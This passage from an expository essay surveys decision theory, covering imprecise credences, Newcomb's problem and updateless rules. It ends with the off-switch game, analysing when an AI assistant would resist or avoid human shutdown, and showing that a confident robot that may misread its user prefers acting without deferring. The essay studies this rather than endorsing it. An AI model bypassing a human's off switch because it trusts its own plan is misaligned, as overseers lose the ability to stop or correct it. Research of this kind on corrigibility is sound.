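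They side with the later of the two conflicting comparisons because anyone with the Allais preferences has to abandon some earlier plans anyway. Before she knows her ticket, such a person plans to take the safe option between A and B and the risky one between C and D. If she learns that her ticket is between 1 and 11, the two choices become identical, so she can't have reason to follow both plans. They see no good reason to require risk-sensitive agents to follow their best earlier plan for beliefs if those agents needn't do so for acts.

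The example also illustrates why Campbell-Moore and Salow think even an agent that cares only about accuracy may be right to avoid evidence. If the agent looks at the evidence, it will conditionalize on it, and it now regards doing so as worse than staying at 0.75.

Their argument assumes partitional evidence, and they set aside the problem that Schoenfield raised for other evidence. The same problem arises for risk-sensitive agents, so one that follows their reasoning would condition on having received its evidence, just as a risk-neutral agent would.

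### More than one probability

Imprecise credences are more closely connected to unclear evidence. Consider the robot that relights the burner whenever its camera registers "safe". With a misreading rate of *m*, this policy is worth 0.95 − 5.95*m*, so the designer needed only an average estimate of *m*. But suppose she knows only that the rate is between 2% and 20%, and has no grounds for thinking any part of that range more likely than another.

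She could represent her uncertainty by a set 𝒫 of probability functions and use the worst-case rule from the example of the lamp and the hidden switch. Its name is *maximin expected utility*, and its formula is

V(*a*) = min over P in 𝒫 of Σₛ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*)

The policy's lowest value in this range is −0.24, so under this rule she leaves the burner off. If she used the middle of the range, 11%, she would value the policy at +0.30 and adopt it. The worst-case rule protects her against a bad camera, but it also leaves the house cold whenever the camera is good.

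Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic argument for treating unknown probabilities differently from known ones. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and green balls, and another holds red and green balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. An expected utility maximiser would do so only if red and green each had a probability below one half in the second urn, which is impossible because the two must sum to one. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, use the same point to explain why no single prior can account for aversion to *ambiguity*, their term for uncertainty without known probabilities. They trained artificial agents to respond to ambiguity by giving them the predictions of several models, which tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations. They also describe a simpler option, in which the agent takes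 a default action when the models disagree strongly.

Maximin treats the least favourable probability as if it were the true one, which may seem too gloomy. Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, avoids this. An act is permissible if at least one function in the set gives it the highest expected utility:

*a* is permissible if, for some P in 𝒫, EU_P(*a*) ≥ EU_P(*b*) for every available act *b*

In the burner case, relighting on "safe" is best at rates up to about 16% and leaving the burner off is best above that, so the rule permits both. An advantage of the rule is that it permits any act that is best by a probability the agent has not ruled out. But it often permits more than one act, so an engineer who wants the robot to do one thing has to add a way to choose between them.

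A similar rule, *maximality*, forbids an act only if a single alternative has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. It agrees with E-admissibility when there are two acts but can differ when there are three. Suppose the probability of rain is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the robot can bet 1 on rain, bet 1 against it, or pay a fee of 0.05 to do neither. At each probability in that range, at least one of the bets is better than paying the fee, so E-admissibility forbids paying it. But neither bet is better across the whole range, so maximality permits paying it.

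### News that widens the range

Grau-Moya and colleagues describe learning as turning ambiguity into ordinary risk, since the models in the set converge as data accumulates. A thousand test readings from the camera would have that effect on the misreading rate. But a single piece of news can turn risk into ambiguity.

Suppose the robot can bet on a fair coin, winning 3 on heads and losing 2 on tails. Every function in its set gives the bet an expected value of 0.5, so it accepts under any of these rules. Let X be an event independent of the coin. The robot knows only that X's probability, *x*, is between 0.1 and 0.9. Before the bet, someone offers to tell the robot whether the coin and X *match*, meaning that either the coin landed heads and X is true, or it landed tails and X is false.

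A match has probability ½ × *x* + ½ × (1 − *x*), which is ½ for every *x*. The probability of heads given a match is therefore

(½ × *x*) / ½ = *x*

and given no match it is 1 − *x*. Either way, the robot's credence in heads goes from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. This is called *dilation*, and the lamp with the hidden switch worked in the same way. The bet is now worth as little as −1.5, so a robot that uses maximin refuses it whichever answer it hears. Since it can foresee this, it would pay up to 0.5 not to be told.

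Under any single function in the set, the news is worth zero or more, as Good's theorem requires. If *x* is 0.9, for example, the news is worth 0.75, because the robot would bet after a match and decline otherwise. The aversion comes from the rule, which uses a different worst case for each answer, as it did with the lamp.

A defender of maximin can say that refusing is reasonable once the robot has heard the news. If it knows that the coin and X match, a bet on heads is a bet on X, and it would have refused a bet on X at those odds all along. The robot's position before the news is hard to defend, because it knows that it will soon refuse a bet that is favourable under every probability it currently takes seriously. Under E-admissibility, the robot may accept after either answer, because accepting is best for some values of *x*. It may also decline, so the rule allows the loss but doesn't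 require it.

Commitment helps here, as it did with the lamp. Judged in advance, a policy of accepting regardless of the news is worth 0.5 under every function. Accepting after only one of the two answers can be worth as little as −0.75, and never accepting is worth 0. A robot that applies maximin to whole policies therefore chooses to accept regardless. But as with risk-weighting, the robot can't in general find the best policy by considering one column at a time.

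### Would an agent choose its own rule?

Another objection to these rules is that they can lead an agent to turn down a sure gain, even when no information is on offer. *Lecture 4* (Pettigrew, 2025) describes a bookmaker who offers a £3 bet on a tennis player winning, at a price of £1, and then a £3 bet on her losing, also for £1. Someone who accepts both makes £1 for certain. An agent with credence ½ and risk function r(p) = p² values each bet at −£0.25 and declines both. So does an agent who uses maximin and puts the player's chance of winning between 0.3 and 0.7. E-admissibility permits declining both bets but doesn't require it, and some of its defenders think this is enough to answer the objection.

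Pettigrew himself thinks that such traps prove little, because a rule that does badly in one unusual situation may make up for it elsewhere. In his example, an agent with r(p) = p³ is equally likely to face the two opposite bets or the same bet twice. By the agent's own rule, the plan to accept the first bet and then the second only if it is the opposite one is worth about −£0.14. The agent prefers declining every bet to this or any other plan, so by its own rule missing out on the pound is worthwhile.

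He therefore prefers to ask whether a rule is self-recommending, given all the decisions an agent might face. Expected utility passes this test when acts and states are independent and the agent knows its own credences. To test the other rules, suppose the agent will be offered a £10 bet on the tennis player at a price equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10.

With credence ½ and r(p) = p², the agent will buy at any price below £2.50. Before it knows the price, it values this policy at about −£0.17, though the policy's expected gain is £0.94, so it would rather never buy. The reason is the same as for the refused signal, with the price in place of the lamp. Over a wider class of decisions, the agent would instead prefer to be less risk-averse. Pettigrew considers all choices between two acts in two states, with utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an agent with credence 0.3 in one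 state. If the agent uses p², it prefers exponents between about 1.2 and 2 to its own, but it doesn't prefer the exponent 1, which is expected utility. So a risk-averse agent does not simply turn into an expected utility maximiser when it reflects on its rule.

Suppose an agent has imprecise credences that put the player's chance between 0.3 and 0.7. E-admissibility permits both buying and not buying at any price between £3 and £7. If the agent tosses a coin at those prices, it does 20p worse on average than if it buys exactly when the price is below £5, whatever the player's chance really is. Acting as though it had a precise credence of ½ therefore has higher expected utility according to every probability function in its set. E-admissibility permits the agent to break ties in this way, and the objection does not apply to an agent that already does. This is why E-admissibility, maximality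 and maximin expected utility are only weakly self-undermining in Pettigrew's 2025 results, meaning that in some cases the rule itself forbids a particular way of following it.

Passing the test does little to distinguish a rule. An older rule, which ignores probabilities and picks the act whose worst possible outcome is best, also passes. It does so because every rule has the same worst case, a decision in which every act might turn out as badly as possible.

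Pettigrew argues that a rule that fails the test can't be a correct theory of rationality, since it could never be irrational for an ideal agent to use a correct one. I don't think this follows for an agent that can't commit itself. Choosing a rule settles many later choices at once. An agent can sensibly want to settle them one way now and still be right to choose differently when each one arrives, just as Campbell-Moore and Salow's agent rightly drops her plan for the lottery. The test matters much more to a designer, because she does settle the later choices at once. If, by her own rule, she prefers that the robot use a different rule, she should install that one.

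### Self-confidence with a range of credences

An agent with imprecise credences may also be unsure what they are, such as whether the lowest credence in its set is 0.3 or 0.31. Isaacs and Levinstein find it plausible that their self-confident rule extends to such agents, but they don't prove it. The natural extension is to condition every function in the set on the agent's actual decision situation, which now includes the set itself, and then apply maximin or E-admissibility.

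Part of the case for self-confidence still holds. If an act is bound to do worse than another given the agent's actual decision situation, then it does worse by every conditional function. An agent following either rule will therefore not choose it, and still obeys Anti-Futility.

The argument from Good's theorem fails for maximin, because conditioning on one's decision situation can cause dilation. Suppose a quirk of the robot's software makes its credence in fog 0.31 if the coin and X match and 0.32 if they don't, and the robot is unsure which number it has stored. Without self-confidence, it accepts the bet on heads, which is worth 0.5. With self-confidence, it conditions on the stored number, which is equivalent to learning whether the coin and X match, and so it declines the bet in both decision situations. It would have done better, by every function in its set, to ignore its own credence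 in fog.

Under E-admissibility, the robot could avoid this problem by selecting one function from its set in advance and using it, conditional on its decision situation. If the robot uses the same function in every situation, then by Good's theorem that function favours the self-confident policy over ignoring the decision situation. But the robot would then be acting on a precise prior, which its designer could have given it from the start, rather than on imprecise credences.

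## What if the agent's choice is itself evidence, or others predict its policy?

If an agent's choice is evidence about the state, the best act depends on whether the choice rule takes that evidence into account. If other people respond to the agent's policy, choosing the best act for each input may no longer produce the best policy, even when the agent knows exactly what evidence it has.

### Evidential and causal expected utility

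Until now, each state has had the same probability whatever the agent did. To drop that assumption, let *s* range over features of the world that the act does not causally affect, and let u(*a*, *s*) be the average utility of everything that act *a* goes on to cause in *s*. The two main theories then differ in a single term:

Evidential: V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) · u(*a*, *s*)

Causal: U(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*)

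*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act using the probability the agent would assign to each state if it learned that it was going to perform that act. *Causal decision theory* uses the agent's current probabilities for every act, on the grounds that the act can't affect the state. If the act carries no information about the state, the two formulas give the same result.

The evidential and causal formulas disagree in *Newcomb's problem*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box has an evidential value of $990,000, and taking both has a value of $11,000. By the causal formula, taking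 both is worth $1,000 more, whatever the agent's credence that the million is there.

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2018), Everitt, Leike and Hutter point out that the predictor need not be much better than chance. With these amounts, any accuracy above 50.05% leads an evidential agent to leave the thousand. They argue that such problems are fairly common, since employers try to predict whether their staff are trustworthy, and that a machine is easier to predict because someone may be able to read its source code.

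### Two cases for the self-confident rule

The self-confident rule replaces the agent's credences with its credences conditional on its actual decision situation. In the evidential formula, P(*s* | *a*) becomes P(*s* | *a*, *D* = *d*), and in the causal formula, P(*s*) becomes P(*s* | *D* = *d*). If the act gives no information about the state beyond what the decision situation already gives, the two new probabilities are equal, and the two self-confident theories prescribe the same act. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss one case for each theory, and in both, the self-confident version prescribes the same act as the standard version of the rival theory.

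In the first case, Andy Egan's *Psychopath Button*, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he would much rather live alongside psychopaths than die. Isaacs and Levinstein add that Paul knows his credences, is confident that he is not a psychopath, and is unsure whether he really prefers the psychopaths dead.

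Suppose Paul is 10% confident that he has that preference. He thinks that half the people who have it are psychopaths and that nobody else is, so he is 5% confident that he is a psychopath. In fact, he does have the preference. By his utilities, pressing gains 1 if he is not a psychopath and loses 10 if he is. The standard causal value of pressing is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45, so by that measure he should press. Conditional on his actual utilities, he is a psychopath with probability ½, and pressing is worth −4.5.

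Paul can't do either calculation directly because he doesn't know his own utilities, but he can reason by cases. If he prefers the psychopaths dead, he is probably one of them, so the self-confident causal rule forbids pressing. If he prefers them alive, the rule forbids pressing because he doesn't want them dead. He can therefore follow the rule without knowing which case he is in. Under the standard rule, he should press in the first case and not in the second, so he can't tell what to do.

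This result depends on whether the evidence of psychopathy is Paul's preference or the act of pressing the button. Suppose many harmless people share his preference, but only psychopaths go through with pressing. Paul knows that he has the preference, and his credence that he is a psychopath is still 5%. Conditioning on his utilities then leaves that credence unchanged, so he should press under the self-confident causal rule, even though pressing would be strong evidence that he was about to die. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that self-confident theories are not open to counterexample in the way that standard theories are, but their conclusion holds for their version of the case and not for this one.

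Their second case is a *medical Newcomb problem*. Susan believes that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but that some underlying condition tends to cause both. Someone offers her a Camel. She knows that she prefers any cigarette to none, but not whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She is convinced that one of these preferences shares a cause with cancer, but is unsure which one her credences link to it. In fact she prefers Camels, and her credences link that preference to cancer.

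Suppose smoking is worth 1 to Susan and cancer costs her 10. Her actual credence in cancer is 40% given that she prefers Camels and 10% given that she prefers Marlboros:

| | prefers Camels | prefers Marlboros |
|---|---|---|
| smoke the Camel | −3 | 0 |
| refuse it | −4 | −1 |

Smoking is better by 1 in each column. But if smoking raises Susan's credence that she prefers Camels to 90%, and refusing lowers it to 10%, her credence in cancer is 37% if she smokes and 13% if she refuses. The evidential value is −2.7 for smoking and −1.3 for refusing, so an evidential agent refuses. If her credences linked cancer to Marlboros instead, smoking the Camel would lower her credence in cancer, and she should accept it. She doesn't know which credences she has, so she can't tell what standard evidential theory requires of her.

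Under the self-confident evidential rule, her brand preference is settled because it is part of her utilities, so smoking gives her no further evidence about it. She gains 1 unit of utility by smoking, no matter which brand she prefers or which brand her credences link to cancer, so she can work out that she should smoke.

This requires smoking to be linked to cancer only through her decision situation. If the condition also weakened her self-control at the last moment, smoking would be evidence of cancer even given her preferences. If, given that she prefers Camels, her chance of cancer is 50% when she smokes and 30% when she refuses, smoking is worth −4 and refusing −3, so the self-confident evidential rule also favours refusing.

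The philosopher Ellery Eells had defended standard evidential theory in a similar way. He argued that an agent can feel its beliefs and desires inclining it towards an act, and that once it has taken this "tickle" into account, the act gives it no further evidence about what caused them. The self-confident rule has the same effect in an agent that feels no tickle. In Newcomb's problem, a self-confident evidential agent takes both boxes if the predictor relied only on the agent's credences, utilities and options. It may still take only the opaque box if the predictor also knew something else, such as which choice rule the agent follows.

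Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that both cases are controversial and leave out details that could be filled in differently. But the reasoning by cases bears out their claim that the self-confident rule is sometimes easier to follow.

### Paying not to know

Suppose an evidential agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once it has looked, it will take both boxes, because that gets it $1,000 more whatever the box contains. A 99% accurate predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. The agent therefore expects $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't. As Everitt and colleagues note, the evidential agent avoids looking, while a causal agent is indifferent because it takes both boxes anyway.

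Good's theorem assumes act-state independence, meaning that the probability of each state doesn't depend on what the agent does. The theorem fails here because the evidential agent's probability of finding the million depends on what it will do after looking.

In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think this example is less damaging than it looks, because the agent is paying to stop its later self from making a choice it now disapproves of. It wouldn't need to pay if it could commit to taking one box. Isaacs and Levinstein also offer another case that involves no later choice.

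John's captors toss a fair coin. They will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns the result, they show him a light in each of two rounds. After tails, the light is red with 90% probability and otherwise green. After heads, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red, and he sees red now.

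If he never pays, 100 cases of tails produce 180 red lights on average, and 100 cases of heads produce 20, so the probability of torture given red is 90%. If he always pays, 100 cases of tails produce 189 red lights: 90 in the first round, another 90 that he has paid for, and 9 in the second round after a green light. By the same count, 100 cases of heads produce 29, so the probability of torture given red is 189/218, or about 86.7%.

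An evidential agent who minds torture enough therefore pays. But half of the people in John's position face torture whether or not they pay. John has only arranged to see more red lights, which makes each one less alarming. David Lewis charged that evidential theory commends the ostrich as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein think this case supports the charge better than Newcomb's problem does, where evidential agents tend to end up rich.

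Counting red lights in this way is disputable when John's two experiences may be exactly alike. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order. They also give a version with twins for readers who think memory loss is itself a failure of rationality.

The self-confident rule doesn't help John, because he may know his decision situation perfectly. His choice is evidence about how often he sees red, not about his preferences. So if John's case refutes evidential theory, it also refutes the self-confident version.

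A causal agent would not pay, and neither would an agent that follows *functional decision theory*. Such an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure had a different output wherever anyone runs it, including inside a predictor. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't commit it to paying for good news. It takes one box because it treats the prediction as depending on its procedure's output, but it keeps its dollar in John's case because the coin doesn't depend on that output.

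### Several acts in a row

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. A hidden state may influence both what the agent does and what it observes. To evaluate a policy, the agent has to predict its next observation, and evidential theory allows two ways of doing so:

- *Action-evidential*: the agent conditions on its history and its next act.
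- *Policy-evidential*: it also conditions on everything it would do later, including in situations that may never arise.

Causal theory has only one natural extension. A causal agent treats its acts as interventions, which cut the link from the hidden state to the act. Its later acts are therefore not evidence about the hidden state, and they can't affect an earlier observation. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone.

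A parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats illustrates the difference between policy-evidential and action-evidential agents. Petting a kitten is pleasant, but it is evidence of having the parasite. The agent may meet a kitten, and before that it can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. A policy-evidential agent treats its policy of not petting kittens as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, so it doesn't see the doctor. An action-evidential agent gets this evidence only when a kitten actually appears, so it goes to the doctor first.

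Everitt and colleagues also wrote programs that follow the three rules, which made these choices:

| | action-evidential | policy-evidential | causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | one box | both boxes |
| with a binding contract for sale | doesn't buy, one box | doesn't buy, one box | buys, one box |
| with a chance to look | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent, both boxes |
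| parasite, with a doctor | doctor, doesn't pet | no doctor, doesn't pet | doctor, pets |

The contract costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. A causal agent that can buy the contract before the prediction does so, and ends up with about $700,000. The evidential agents get the $1 million without it. Everitt and colleagues hold that the goal is to get the most utility, which means taking one box and petting the kitten. They conclude that neither causal nor evidential decision theory is the final answer.

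Everitt and colleagues require that a policy-evidential agent would still want to follow its plan when the time came. This rules out the agent making rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rains. It also limits how far the agent can benefit from having a policy. The agent conditions on everything it has observed so far, so once it has seen what is in the box, it takes both boxes.

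### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009) isolates this limit with a thought experiment in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. The agent first hears of all this when Omega tells it the coin has landed tails.

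| | heads | tails | expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay when asked | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying is clearly better. Once the coin lands tails, paying only loses the agent $100, and it neither causes a gain nor is evidence of one. Causal and evidential agents therefore both refuse, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports. Either would have signed a binding contract to pay before the toss, but Nesov's agent has no opportunity to do so.

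The agent's evidence is partitional, and the agent is certain of it. Conditionalizing, conditioning on receipt and the self-confident rule all lead to refusal, and no further input to the chooser would help. The problem is that the column-by-column derivation of the best policy requires the utility in each state to depend only on the act prescribed for the input in that state, but in the mugging, the utility after heads depends on the act prescribed for tails. We therefore have to write the utility as u(π, *s*), a function of the whole policy and the state. We can still sort the states into columns by input, but we can no longer choose the best act for each column separately. Refusing after tails instead of paying raises the tails column's contribution from −50 to 0 but lowers the heads column's contribution from 5,000 to 0.

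We could instead make the prediction part of the state. Utility would then depend only on the state and the prescribed act, but the probability of "heads, and Omega expects payment" would depend on the policy. The derivation fails either way, because the act prescribed in one column affects the total in another.

This can happen with an ordinary predictor, such as an insurer that reads the boiler robot's program once, before the year begins. Suppose there is an alarm in half of all years. In years without one, the insurer refunds 10 if the program would have made the robot pay 1 for an inspection after an alarm. The inspection is useless to the household, so the robot saves 1 by refusing it after an alarm, but before the year begins, the policy of paying is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.5.

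The best policy also depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If the agent meets this being with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, the paying policy is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and the refusing policy $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. (Another reader calculated 9/29, or 31%, by treating Omega's request as $1,000.) Someone who thinks both beings are equally likely should therefore plan to refuse. Nesov replied that one can plan to pay only in the exact situation he described. That is enough if an agent that meets Omega can be confident that the second being isn't also watching.

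### Updateless rules

An *updateless rule* picks the policy that is best by the prior and follows it whatever the agent then observes:

choose π to maximise Σₛ P(*s*) · u(π, *s*), then on input *i* perform π(*i*)

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Updateless decision theories*, credits the idea to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. Despite the name, an updateless agent can do different things after different observations, but it doesn't discard the states that an observation rules out. After tails, it still gives heads a weight of one half when it evaluates its policy, so it pays Omega.

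When nobody responds to the policy, u(π, *s*) depends only on the act it prescribes in *s*, so we can again find the best policy column by column. If the input is the agent's evidence, this amounts to conditioning on having received that evidence. Conditioning on receipt is therefore a simpler way to find the updateless policy, as long as no one's behaviour depends on what the agent would do with other evidence.

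Yudkowsky adds that updateless agents resist simple forms of blackmail and refuse bad bargains. Suppose someone proposes how to split $10 with the agent, and both get nothing if the agent refuses. Once the proposer has offered $1, the agent gets more by accepting than by refusing. But a proposer who predicts that the agent will accept $1 will offer $1, while one who predicts that it will refuse anything below $5 has reason to offer $5.

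The formula doesn't specify how to calculate what would follow from a policy, and versions of the theory calculate it differently. Functional decision theory treats the agent's procedure as an abstract object that a predictor can also run. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a causal version, in which the agent evaluates policies instead of single acts and refuses to condition on some of its observations. He thinks this refusal becomes a virtue when the agent has to give others reliable assurances. He expects the theory to matter more for machines than for people, because machines are more likely to have copies and to run on code that others can read.

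An updateless agent also needs a prior, and it isn't obvious which one. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, Omega uses the millionth digit of π, with an even digit counting as heads. If the digit is odd, an agent whose prior includes all of mathematics assigns probability 0 to an even digit, so it refuses to pay. An agent whose prior assigns probability one half to each parity pays. A robot's designer can use her own prior, as in the earlier comparison of choice rules, but she still has to decide how much knowledge to include in it.

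### Different questions or competing answers?

One response is that an agent that pays Omega and one that refuses are answering different questions. *What makes a theory of intelligence useful* distinguishes *action theory*, which is about which act is best, from *policy theory*, which is about which decision-making policy is best when the environment may read the policy directly. The post adds *agent theory*, which is about how best to build an agent physically, where limits on computation also matter. On this view, refusing can be the best act even though paying belongs to the best policy, so the two positions don't conflict.

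Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, makes a similar distinction by comparing decision theory to experimental science. An experimenter can vary either the act or the decision theory that the agent follows, and measure how much money the agent ends up with. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns more if only the act varies and the contents of the boxes are held fixed, but taking one tends to earn more if the theory varies, because the predictor responds to the theory. The same holds if both boxes are transparent. Causal and evidential agents then take both boxes and tend to end up poor, while an agent that would leave the thousand tends to find the million.

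Greene, however, defends theories that do well in the second experiment as accounts of rational decision, and Barnett makes the same claim for his policy-based theory. Both therefore disagree with the causal theorist about what an agent should do when it faces the boxes.

Some defenders of updateless rules also argue that a decision problem must include how the agent could come to face it, as well as the agent's beliefs and options. If a perfect predictor fills the opaque box for exactly those agents that would leave the thousand even if they saw that the box was empty, such agents never see an empty box. Criticising them for leaving the thousand in that case means criticising them for something that never happens. This argument is weaker when the predictor is only 99% accurate, since a few of these agents then do face an empty box and get nothing.

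Another argument appeals to the unity of an agent's choices. They normally serve a common purpose, so a rule that sets them against one another seems to give the agent bad advice. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid after the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 for certain, while one that always refuses gets nothing. Once asked, a causal agent refuses because its payment can't affect what it would have done after the other result. An evidential agent may pay because its payment is evidence that it would also have paid after the other result.

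A defender of refusal can answer that an agent may coherently care only about the world it is actually in. Such an agent has no reason to give up $100 for a result that didn't occur. This position is consistent in the original mugging, where an agent that refuses is better off after tails than one that pays. In the symmetric version, the refusing agent has to accept that, however the coin lands, it will be $9,900 worse off in the actual world than an agent that pays. Causal theorists already say something similar about Newcomb's problem, where the predictor rewards a choice they regard as irrational.

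For a designer, the policy question comes first, because the predictor reads the program she installs. But she faces the act question herself if she can change the program later. Once there has been an alarm, the boiler's owner would save 1 by patching the robot to refuse the inspection. An insurer who foresees this will not offer the refund based on the code alone, so the robot's policy yields its 4.5 only if the insurer also trusts the owner not to change the program.

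## Does uncertainty about human preferences make an AI agent accept being switched off?

An owner who wants to change a robot's program may first have to switch the robot off. A robot that maximises expected utility can have a reason to stop her because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the robot is unsure what its owner wants, it also has a reason to let her switch it off, because her pressing the switch is evidence that its plan is bad for her. But this reason can be weak, and it disappears if the robot is confident enough in its plan and thinks that it might misread her.

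### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this with one robot and one human. The robot has a plan whose utility for the human is U. She knows U and the robot doesn't, but the robot's only aim is to maximise her utility. It has three options:

- **Act.** The robot carries out its plan without giving her a chance to stop it, which is worth U.
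- **Do nothing.** The robot switches itself off, which is worth 0.
- **Defer.** The robot announces its plan and waits. The human either lets it proceed, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

A rational human lets the robot proceed exactly when U is at least 0. Let G be the plan's expected gain, counting only the cases where U is positive and weighting them by probability. Let L be its expected loss in the cases where U is negative, written as a positive number. Acting is worth G − L and deferring is worth G, so deferring beats the better of the other two options by

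Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses expected value by letting a rational human decide whether to switch it off, and that it gains expected value whenever it thinks its plan could be either good or bad.

Neth illustrates it with Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant that is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob's credences about the hotel's utility for her are spread evenly from −40 to 60. There is a 60% chance that she would like it, with an average utility of 30, and a 40% chance that she wouldn't, with an average of −20. So G is 18 and L is 8. Booking is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18.

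If Rob's credences instead range from −10 to 90, it is 90% confident that she would like the hotel. G is then 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and L is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 40.5. Rob still defers, but deferring gains it only 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to Good's theorem, with the human's decision as the information. Their game needs weaker assumptions than the theorem in one respect, because deferring to a rational human is at least as good as acting or doing nothing in every state. Deferring yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. A robot that used risk-weighted expected utility or maximin would therefore also have no reason to avoid deferring.

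The result requires the human's decision to depend on U. If lightning switched the robot off with some fixed probability, waiting would be worth a weighted average of U and 0, and the robot could do at least as well by choosing the better of acting and doing nothing. The robot must also be uncertain about U. If it is sure what U is, it gains nothing by asking a rational human and loses by asking one who sometimes makes mistakes.

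### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that a robot shouldn't always defer. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. They also model an adult who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. She lets the robot proceed with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's credences about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

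Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the human's approval depends strongly on how good the plan is. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

Making a robot extremely unsure of human preferences to guarantee that it defers can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. The more plans the robot had to choose between, the more value it lost from added uncertainty.

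### Misreading Alice

Neth gives two reasons why Rob might not defer. One is that Rob might not value learning, for instance because it is averse to risk or ambiguity, or doubts that it will update correctly. He notes that this matters only if Rob chooses again after hearing Alice's answer. An engineer can avoid the problem by connecting her answer directly to the booking system, so that Rob doesn't have to update on it.

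Neth's other reason is harder to remove. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. Suppose that, whether or not she would like the hotel, there is a probability *e* that the answer Rob acts on is the wrong one. Deferring is then worth

(1 − *e*) × G − *e* × L

In the second hotel case, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41*e* and booking at once is worth 40, so booking at once is better if *e* is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

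| misreading rate | booking, given a "no" | deferring | booking at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | 40.5 | 40 |
| 1% | −0.8 | 40.1 | 40 |
| 2% | 2.8 | 39.7 | 40 |
| 10% | 20 | 36.4 | 40 |

At a rate of 2%, Rob would want to book even after a "no", because there is still a 16% chance that Alice would like the hotel, and she would gain much more from a good booking than lose from a bad one. All the assumptions of Good's theorem hold here, and Rob has no objection to hearing her answer, since listening and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking at once. Neth concludes that deferring is not the same as learning, because a robot that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer.

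The threshold depends on how confident Rob is. When acting is better than doing nothing, deferring is better than acting only if *e* is below L / (G + L). In the first hotel case, that is 8/26, or about 31%, so Rob would defer even to a very unreliable Alice. If Rob's credences ranged from −10 to 990, the threshold would be about 0.01%. This formula implies Neth's point that any positive misreading rate is too high if the robot is confident enough.

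The value of deferring also depends on which answers Rob misreads. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive this value when the human's error rates differ for good and bad plans. In the second hotel case, mistaking "yes" for "no" at rate *e*₁ lowers the value by 40.5*e*₁, while mistaking "no" for "yes" at rate *e*₂ lowers it by 0.5*e*₂. Rob would therefore still defer if it missed half of Alice's refusals, as long as it never misheard a "yes". An engineer could keep Rob willing to ask by making it less likely to register a refusal, but that would defeat much of the purpose of the switch.

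Neth's example may make deference look more fragile than it is, because in it the agent is as likely to misread Alice about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. If she instead made the kind of mistakes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, with β = 6.6, she would wrongly reject a hotel worth 10 to her about 18% of the time, but one worth 45 only about 0.1% of the time. She would be wrong in about 8% of all cases, and deferring would still be about as good as booking. This helps only if the errors come from Alice's judgment, because a noisy microphone would cause just as many errors when the stakes are higher.

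### Should Rob defer anyway?

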